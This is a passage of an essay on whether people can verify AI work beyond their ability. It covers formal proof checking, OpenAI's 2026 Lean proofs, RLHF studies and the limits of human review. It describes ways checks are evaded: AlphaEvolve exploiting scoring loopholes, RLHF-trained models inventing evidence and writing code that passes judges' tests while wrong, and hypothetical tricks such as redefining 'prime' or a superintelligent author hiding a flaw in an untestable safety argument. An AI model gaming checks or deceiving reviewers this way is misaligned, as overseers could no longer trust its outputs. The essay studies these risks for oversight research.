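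Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks people cannot check. Carlsmith considers a future in which developers train AI on tasks with clear numerical measures until it becomes good at work they cannot evaluate well. He worries that this would require more powerful and general systems, which would be more likely to secretly work against their developers. Such training would also produce the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which an AI is highly useful for work people cannot check.

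### Plans that leave decisions for later

Soares points out that a real plan branches as results come in, which is a different reason to think that people cannot check the most important outputs in time. If a research programme has thirty experiments with two possible results each, there are more than a billion possible sequences of results, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. A surprising result may also force researchers to rethink their basic concepts, so whoever writes the plan must work out in advance how to rethink them after each such result, even though most of these results will never occur.

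People send a scientist instead of writing a plan for every possible result, because a scientist has to respond only to the results that actually come up. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. He compares the problem to chess, where no program could print all its moves before the game begins.

He concludes that asking an AI for a plan of this kind can have four outcomes. The AI may find no plan, or it may run out of time or memory, and both outcomes are useless. It may propose a plan that includes running some reasoning system. Or it may request new observations at every stage and give only the next action, whose purpose people will usually not understand. In the last two cases, people who approve the plan are trusting whatever makes the later decisions.

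Some readers thought Soares underestimated what fixed instructions could do. One suggested that an AI might find patterns in chess that nobody has seen and explain them so well that a beginner could beat a strong player. A casual player replied that chess depends on calculating moves quickly, which no book can do for the reader. Another was sure that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would easily beat a beginner who had read the best possible book. They were all arguing from intuition, as one of them admitted, and chess is far simpler than most of the problems people want AI to solve.

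A more serious limit to Soares's argument is that many valuable outputs are products, not plans. The search for a drug may involve thousands of branching decisions, but it produces a single molecule, which doctors can test without reviewing those decisions. AlphaEvolve works like this on a small scale. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the search programs it writes can be hard to interpret, but the objects those programs find are still well-defined pieces of mathematics that people can study. Soares allows that a cure for cancer might come from enormous amounts of fast trial and error, but says he knows of no pivotal act that looks so easy.

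His argument therefore supports the narrow claim about pivotal acts much better than the broad claim about valuable outputs. Even a search for a product raises his problem if the AI must act in the world to carry it out, for instance by running its own laboratory.

### Research that only thought can evaluate

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a well-defined measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", where he includes physics, biology and mathematics, they use experiments, formal methods such as proof, or both. In "conceptual research", they can only think about the work and argue about it. Philosophy and predictions about the far future are his standard examples, along with some political debates.

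He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual research, because scientists have reached agreement on a great deal and philosophers have not. Fields where experiments are hard to run fall in between. Economists, for example, often have to rely on existing data. Philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. But someone who needs to act on philosophical advice wants to know whether it is true, and can't tell that from its quality as philosophy.

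Research can be deep and original without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, even though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Relativity, also one of Christiano's examples, is a good reply to the premise about missing facts because it changed physics with knowledge that nobody else had.

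Carlsmith still expects that making superintelligence safe will require a good deal of work that people can evaluate only by thinking. His examples include identifying new kinds of threat, choosing an overall strategy and judging arguments that a system is safe. Mistakes in this work could also do more harm than mistakes in making AI more capable, where developers can usually try again after a failure.

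He is more hopeful about an earlier goal, an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks developers can probably reach it mainly through experiments, and that such an AI could then help people find better ways to evaluate the conceptual work. If he is right, people can check the outputs they need first by testing them.

Experiments still require judgement, because somebody has to decide what to measure and what the measurement means. The A-Lab's robots produced powders and X-ray patterns, but whether these showed a new material depended on what counts as new and on which crystal structures the analysts considered. Carlsmith accepts this, but replies that rival interpretations usually lead to further predictions that researchers can test. The A-Lab's critics, for example, could check the same X-ray data for known compounds.

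Automatic scoring depends on judgement too. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in their checks instead of solving the problem. Suppose a solution must be a curve that never falls below zero, but the scoring program checks only a finite set of points. A curve that dips below zero between those points gets full marks. The mathematicians had to notice such answers and write better checks. They usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

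In most science this slows checking but doesn't prevent it, because researchers can keep testing until only one interpretation fits the evidence. But the objection is serious when they need to know that a result will hold in conditions they cannot try beforehand. Experiments can show how today's AI systems behave, but people must rely at least partly on reasoning to judge whether a much more capable system would behave the same way.

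### Could people recognise a textbook from the future?

Some readers of Soares's argument tested it by imagining that an AI hands over the alignment textbook researchers would otherwise have written decades from now, an output with no branching plan in it. One reader thought that an output could be good enough for a pivotal act and people could still check it, because they could understand such a book well enough to be sure that an AI built according to it would be safe. He did not offer this as a practical strategy, since he expected any AI capable of writing the book to be capable of taking over the world.

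Another doubted that people could tell the true textbook from a manipulative fake written by a superintelligence. He said that nearly everyone has found an argument compelling and realised much later that it was wrong.

The book's defender answered that a first impression is very different from the verdict of a group of clever people who spend months looking for loopholes. He expected that even a superintelligence could not deceive such a group. Kempe's proof counts against his view, since mathematicians were slow to find its flaw even though their field has exact standards and Kempe was not trying to trick anyone.

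Another reply was that people can judge some plans but only believe they can judge others, and that they can't tell which kind they have from how certain they feel. They would need a separate reason to think the AI was not deceiving them, and would then be relying on what they know about the AI instead of on their reading of the book. The defender suggested that people could identify in advance some kinds of plan that are hard to fake, and accept only those. Christiano's policy for programs he cannot judge is similar.

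This policy would work well for much of the textbook. Readers could check its theorems by computer and repeat its experiments on small AI systems that can't do much harm. A dishonest author would leave those parts correct and put the flaw in the argument that a superintelligence would behave as the small systems did. Readers could not test that argument until they had built a superintelligence.

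## How far does machine checking of mathematical proofs go?

Theorems would be the easiest part of an AI-written textbook to check. Each step of a proof either follows from the earlier steps or doesn't, and a fairly small program can check them all, whoever wrote them. Mathematics is therefore the most favourable case for people who hope to use an AI's knowledge without trusting the AI. In 2026 OpenAI tested this hope in practice by publishing hundreds of AI-written proofs that even experts struggled to read.

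### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI uses, a theorem begins with a formal statement, such as "for every whole number n there is a whole number m with m > n". The proof is a second piece of text, called a proof term, and the statement determines what form it must take. To prove a claim about every n, the term must be a function that takes any n and returns a proof of the claim for that n. To prove that some m exists, the term must contain a particular number and a proof that it has the right property. The term for this example is a function that takes n and returns n + 1, with a proof from Lean's library that n + 1 > n, so one short function covers infinitely many cases.

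The kernel is the part of Lean that decides whether a term proves a statement. It applies a short list of fixed rules in several thousand lines of code. Programmers have written independent versions, so a reader can check the same proof with different software. The rest of the process can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel rejects a faulty term whether a student or a superintelligence produced it. Greater intelligence doesn't help a hostile author prove something false unless the author finds a bug in the kernel.

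Anyone checking a Lean proof still has to watch for a few tricks. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean then treats the step as proved but gives a warning. A user can also add new axioms, including false ones. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on, and the list includes any use of "sorry". A Lean file can also run its own code during the check, which a hostile author could use to tamper with the check. A careful reader therefore exports the finished proof term and verifies it with a separate program.

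### Proofs too long for referees

Human readers took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that nobody could read in full. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Many mathematicians disliked having to trust the program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant, so readers then had to trust only Coq's general-purpose kernel.

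Referees had similar trouble checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than a grocer's pile of oranges, about 74%. Thomas Hales announced the proof in 1998. It combined about 300 pages of argument with very large computer calculations. After about four years, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations. Hales began a formal proof in 2003, and his team finished it in 2014.

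De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than through formal checking. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work. Mathematicians become more confident in the result as it survives this scrutiny. Nobody can read a long formal verification, they wrote, so people must either believe it blindly or not believe it at all. They were writing about the verification of computer programs, but the argument applies equally to a formal proof that no mathematician can follow.

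De Millo and his co-authors describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. De Millo and his co-authors took this as evidence that a proof by itself adds little confidence. But it also shows how weak the social process of checking proofs can be, since the topologists settled the question by two proofs to one without finding the false step, which a formal check could have found.

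In 1979, the work needed to write formal proofs was a good reason not to rely on machine checking. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would be about two thousand pages long, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. AI has since made formal proofs much easier to write.

### OpenAI's proofs of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems was hard to establish without expert review. By August it had published ten more results, all with Lean proofs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), none of these proofs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

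OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved that this can happen. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of the model, working together, reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

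Anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody needs to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out. Understanding the proof has taken much longer. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months later. The Lean version had convinced them it was worth the effort.

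On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a formal proof and 216 do not.

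OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after one day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

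Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the proofs without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results. Both men were giving first impressions and had not worked through the proofs as referees would.

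Formalisation has become much faster. Hales's team needed eleven years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture. OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* (2026) reports that the company had Lean proofs of two of them the day after its models found the arguments.

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be "convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to the Hindustan Times. Until then, other mathematicians cannot check the proof, by hand or by machine.

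### What a formal check leaves open

A kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Suppose an AI claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its Lean file defines "prime" to mean "odd". The theorem is then easy to prove, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1, which are both odd. Lean accepts the proof, and the stated theorem still reads exactly like Goldbach's conjecture, so somebody has to read the definition to catch the trick.

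Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof. People can also write the statement themselves before an AI starts work, so that the AI cannot alter the definitions. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, for example, gives Lean statements of all four versions of the problem that the Clay Institute accepts. This is harder for Yang–Mills theory, because mathematicians must first agree on what it means for the theory to exist.

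A statement can also match the official problem and still answer a different question from the one a reader has in mind. Two of the Clay versions require a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always moves smoothly. The other two require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's proof gives such an example, starting with a fluid at rest, so the outside force causes all the motion. The result therefore settles the problem as the institute posed it, but not whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

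The formal proof may also differ from the paper that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the argument Astra was asked to translate is still wrong.

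Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker, by a different calculation. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

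Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no program can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a program that works for every possible text, but an author can often remove the ambiguity from a particular one. People who only need the theorem can ignore the written proof, but anyone who uses a lemma from it elsewhere needs to check that Lean has verified the lemma.

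A formal check doesn't establish that a result is new, either. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Machine checking also does not give anyone an understanding of the proof. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the collection. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. It relied on a strange recursive construction, its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask Astra to work out what one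 central component was supposed to do.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right that a formal proof can leave mathematicians without the understanding they want, but wrong that it leaves them with only blind faith. Moshkovitz has good reason to believe the theorem if the formal statement is right, even though the method looks alien to her. Her situation resembles Yudkowsky's air conditioner, except that people can confirm that the solution works. The premise about foresight fails for such an output, because its users need to know only that the theorem is true, and the kernel can establish that without anyone following the reasoning.

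Arbital's confined AI would show only that a theorem is provable, and mathematicians usually want more than that. To learn new methods, they would have to read the proof and any explanation that came with it, and the kernel does not check the explanation.

### When a false theorem is dangerous

Mathematicians can usually be wrong for a while without serious consequences. Kempe's error did little harm, and parts of his method survived in later proofs. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other people ignore. A false theorem does damage only when somebody relies on it, and mathematicians who build on it often run into a contradiction. OpenAI's sign error spread to two other manuscripts, but withdrawing them was enough to undo the damage.

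A mistake in a proof is more dangerous when people rely on the theorem for security. In 2004 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method of encrypting messages, with a proof that attackers could not forge them. It became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a way to forge messages. The proof contained a mistake of a kind that proof assistants can catch, but readers had missed it for fourteen years.

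Under Yudkowsky's argument, the worst case would be a false theorem that a new AI design will stay under human control. Developers who relied on it even once might have no chance to correct the mistake. A kernel could rule out a faulty step in the proof. But the theorem would describe a mathematical model of the AI and its surroundings, and people would still have to judge whether the real system behaves like the model.

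## How well do people judge AI work beyond their own ability?

When an AI produces a research paper, a plan or advice, there is usually no formal proof for a machine to check, so people have to judge the work. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, describes five bottlenecks in this kind of supervision. People have limited attention, they can verify only what their expertise covers, and their judgement is biased and depends on context. They also disagree about values and find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise.

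Experiments with AI output mainly provide evidence about how attention, expertise and bias affect people's judgement. The remedy for a bad judgement depends on which of these caused it. For example, extra reviewers help when everyone is short of time, but not when none of them would recognise the flaw however long they looked.

### Training an AI on people's approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing more answers like these.

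*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the right answer to each question. The researchers hired 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes with the passage and the model's argument.

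The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, judges earned more for correct decisions.

After RLHF, the models' outputs were correct only slightly more often, but judges approved more of them. The miss rates below cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

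| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with ratings of general chatbot answers | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, people were wrong more than half the time after reading the trained model's arguments, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. Judges kept up their effort after the model's training. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

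The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but judges found the inventions more convincing after training. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied more on testing. Wrong programs could pass every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find in the code.

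The programming reward encouraged this. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the task, and its wrong outputs misled judges far less often. Rewarding the model for passing simple tests made it an adversarial producer, one whose outputs are selected for passing the check, although nobody had set out to build a deceptive model.

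Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the passage at all. A model trained this way can learn to write convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones.

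Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with whole passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They report that the original team replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, though the original paper does not mention this. Chandna and colleagues tested their corrections in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They still think the risk is plausible.

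*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised a model's satisfaction ratings and also its use of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths. This is some further evidence that people can approve of a model more even as it becomes less honest. These findings on honesty cover only the model's wording, not whether any reader believed it.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about human judges less. The judges had the passage in front of them and still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from models trained to sound right. However, the questions were within their ability. The passages would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read and the judges had three, so their mistakes are evidence of limited attention more than limited expertise.

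### Reviewers who run out of time

People can run short of attention at work too. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

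The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half without comment. Meanwhile, the share that AI programs reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

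The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. People therefore commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled. The reviewers presumably understood this code well enough to judge it, since they wrote similar code themselves, but they did not have time to read it all.

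He et al. had no record of which changes were faulty, so they looked for signs of trouble afterwards. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out problems that these measures miss, such as undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. Yudkowsky's argument is about flaws that stay hidden until they do great damage, and a low rate of reversals is weak evidence about those.

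Scientific reviewers may face the same problem. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) notes that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to save time by treating clear, thorough prose as a sign of clear thinking and careful method, which worked reasonably well while good writing took effort. Kostakos argues that AI has made this shortcut useless and that reviewers should now mostly ignore the writing.

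### Experts who know the question well

Experts with plenty of time can judge an AI's research in much more depth. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

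For each question, an AI agent (a system that can run programs and experiments by itself) using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. An author of the original human paper then marked it on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

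The papers scored 2 and 1. Viet Nguyen, who marked the paper on tables, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after the few it tried had failed. David Africa, who marked the one on personas, found the experiments bizarre and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact. Both were impressed by the literature review and the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also found the agents' opening ideas similar to their own. A repeat of one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

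Both reviewers also found the prose very hard to follow, even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. Kostakos's assumption that all submissions will now be well written does not fit these two papers.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. There was also no objective answer key, only the reviewers' opinions. A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of Yudkowsky's argument is that the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and had done better work than the agents, so the papers were well within their ability to judge. The experiment shows that such experts can confidently reject bad work, but not whether they would recognise a flaw in work far better than their own.

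Ordinary expert review is less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. The second figure is higher because the conference rejects most papers, and the committees agreed on many of those rejections.

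Experts also notice different things. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the criticisms two human reviewers made of the same paper overlapped by only 3.4%. If most of those criticisms were right, a single expert misses most of what is wrong with a paper.

A larger panel would catch more, but detailed review is slow. The marking in the Kirgis experiment took days of expert time, so the researchers could study only two papers. Few fields have enough experts to review everything AI agents could produce that closely.

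### How much does being convinced count for?

A person who has not spent months on a question may have to judge an AI's argument by whether it convinces her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

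Some participants talked to one of 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. The AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters studied the AI's methods and practised against it without significantly improving their results. The researchers also made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. With these limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

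Listeners could barely tell whether the claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had the claims fact-checked and found a correlation of 0.05 between the share that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were also associated with changes of opinion, and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate claims were.

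These experiments measured whether AI could persuade people, not whether people could find its errors. The participants' task was to discuss a policy, and there is no answer key for whether a policy is good. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers reached again, typically ten months later. But someone who has approved an AI's plan may be unable to undo it by then.

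In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

The results are a good reason not to treat feeling convinced as evidence that an AI is right. They are a weaker objection to the idea that a group of clever people could spend months looking for loopholes in a textbook from the future. Such a group could set its own pace, look things up and argue among themselves, which is hard to do in a conversation where one side produces hundreds of words per turn. People who must question an AI directly could also insist on short, slow answers, although the slower AI still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters.

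### Can people learn to judge better?

People can sometimes learn enough from an AI to understand ideas they missed at first. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

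Researchers first looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's neural network that might represent the idea behind a series of moves. They discarded any pattern that added nothing to what they found in human games, and any that they could not teach to another AI. They used the remaining patterns to select chess positions that illustrated each idea. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue playing on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, in preparation for regrouping its pieces on the queen's side.

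Four of the world's best grandmasters tried to solve chess positions. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four found its choices more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. In the strong form of Yudkowsky's argument, people cannot recognise a good strategy even after seeing it. The grandmasters learned from examples to use some of AlphaZero's strategies that they had overlooked, so people's inability to judge an AI's ideas may be temporary.

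The study cannot show how many of an AI's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only ideas that another program had managed to learn. They also taught the ideas to only four people, all among the most talented in the world at the task.

The answer key was AlphaZero's own choice of move. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a position, a grandmaster who learned its idea would have learned the mistake and still scored a point. Chess players can discover such mistakes by trying an idea in real games and seeing whether it wins. People who learn an AI's ideas about military strategy or AI alignment may have no comparable test. They could adopt the AI's mistakes and feel that they were learning, as many of Hackenburg's participants did when the AI gave them false information.

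### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can measure how often people approve wrong outputs only if they know which outputs are wrong. Wen and colleagues knew this in their experiments because other people had already answered the questions and written the tests. No experiment can directly measure this rate for outputs that nobody can check, which are the kind that item 30 of Yudkowsky's list is about.

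Researchers can simulate judging work beyond one's ability by giving judges less time or knowledge than the people who wrote the answer key. But the gap between those two groups may be a poor guide to the gap between human experts and a superintelligence. A superintelligence might make its errors much harder to find than those of the small models in Wen's study. On the other hand, a well-funded team of experts would have months of time, laboratories and colleagues to consult, all of which Wen's judges lacked.

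Researchers could also record people's judgements before the answer is known. Mathematicians could say which of OpenAI's unformalised proofs they believe before anyone checks them in Lean, and doctors could rate an AI's proposed drugs before the trials. The results would show how often experts wrongly approve outputs that nobody could check at the time. This works only if the answer eventually becomes known. For a claim that a new AI will stay under human control, that may happen only after people have relied on the claim.

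## What does a check against the specification leave unchecked?

Experts who cannot judge a design produced by an AI as a whole can still write a specification, a list of what the finished product must do, and test the product against it. Suppose a farmer asks an AI for a weedkiller that kills thistles within a week and leaves wheat unharmed. She has three separate things to find out before she sprays her fields.

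1. Does the weedkiller do what she specified? A trial on a small plot can tell her.
2. Did she specify the right thing? She may also need it to break down before the next sowing, and have forgotten to ask for that.
3. What else does it do? It might kill bees, drift into a river, or cause a kind of harm that nobody has described yet.

A check against the specification shows only whether she got what she asked for. She can improve the specification by thinking harder about what she wants or by asking other farmers. But to know that the weedkiller does nothing else harmful, she would have to establish a universal property whose cases nobody can list. A single formula could describe every setting of the machine with 100 switches, but the weedkiller's cases include every organism, soil and chemical it will come into contact with, and some of its effects may depend on chemistry that nobody has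 discovered.

The farmer can turn any harm she thinks of into a requirement, such as "does not kill bees", and test for it. If she writes "does no harm", she has said what she wants but still doesn't know what to test.

### Flaws that buyers do not look for

Wentworth thinks shoppers constantly miss flaws in what they buy. In his 2024 comparison of his views with Christiano's, he considers the goods in his house, such as his keyboard, chair, refrigerator and water bottle. He predicts that if he researched one at random in depth, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed, and that a better version would have been worth the cost. The maker has little reason to fix such a flaw, because buyers who don't notice it won't pay more for a version without it.

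Wentworth's clearest example is ergonomics. Someone who works at a badly placed screen tilts her neck without noticing, and hours later it hurts. When she bought her chair, she could easily check whether it was comfortable, but she did not know to check the angle of her neck. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to make the same kind of mistake by accepting work that is good only in the ways they know how to check.

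One reader replied that hidden flaws in a refrigerator hardly matter unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Most buyers could not build a refrigerator, so they are much better off with a flawed one. Another reader said he mostly discovers clever features he had missed when he looks into popular products. Wentworth's prediction is so far based on his own impressions. Studying a random sample of goods could test it, but that would take a lot of work.

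The reply about refrigerators defends delegation well in general but, like Christiano's everyday examples, it assumes that a missed flaw does limited damage. Wentworth argued that, for AI risk, a single property is enough to block the plan if people need it to survive and cannot verify it. He told his critics that he was not claiming every important property is hard to check.

### Where the bugs are in proven software

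A mathematical proof is the most thorough way to check a program against a specification, so bugs that remain in proven software are good evidence of what such checks miss. The best-known example of proven software is CompCert, a compiler that translates programs written in C into processor instructions. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the translated program behaves as the original does.

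CompCert's proof works very well for the parts of the compiler it covers. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs, found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM but none in the verified parts of CompCert. This reliability took a lot of work. Only 13% of CompCert's original 35,000 or so lines of Coq code did the compiling, and the rest were specifications and proofs.

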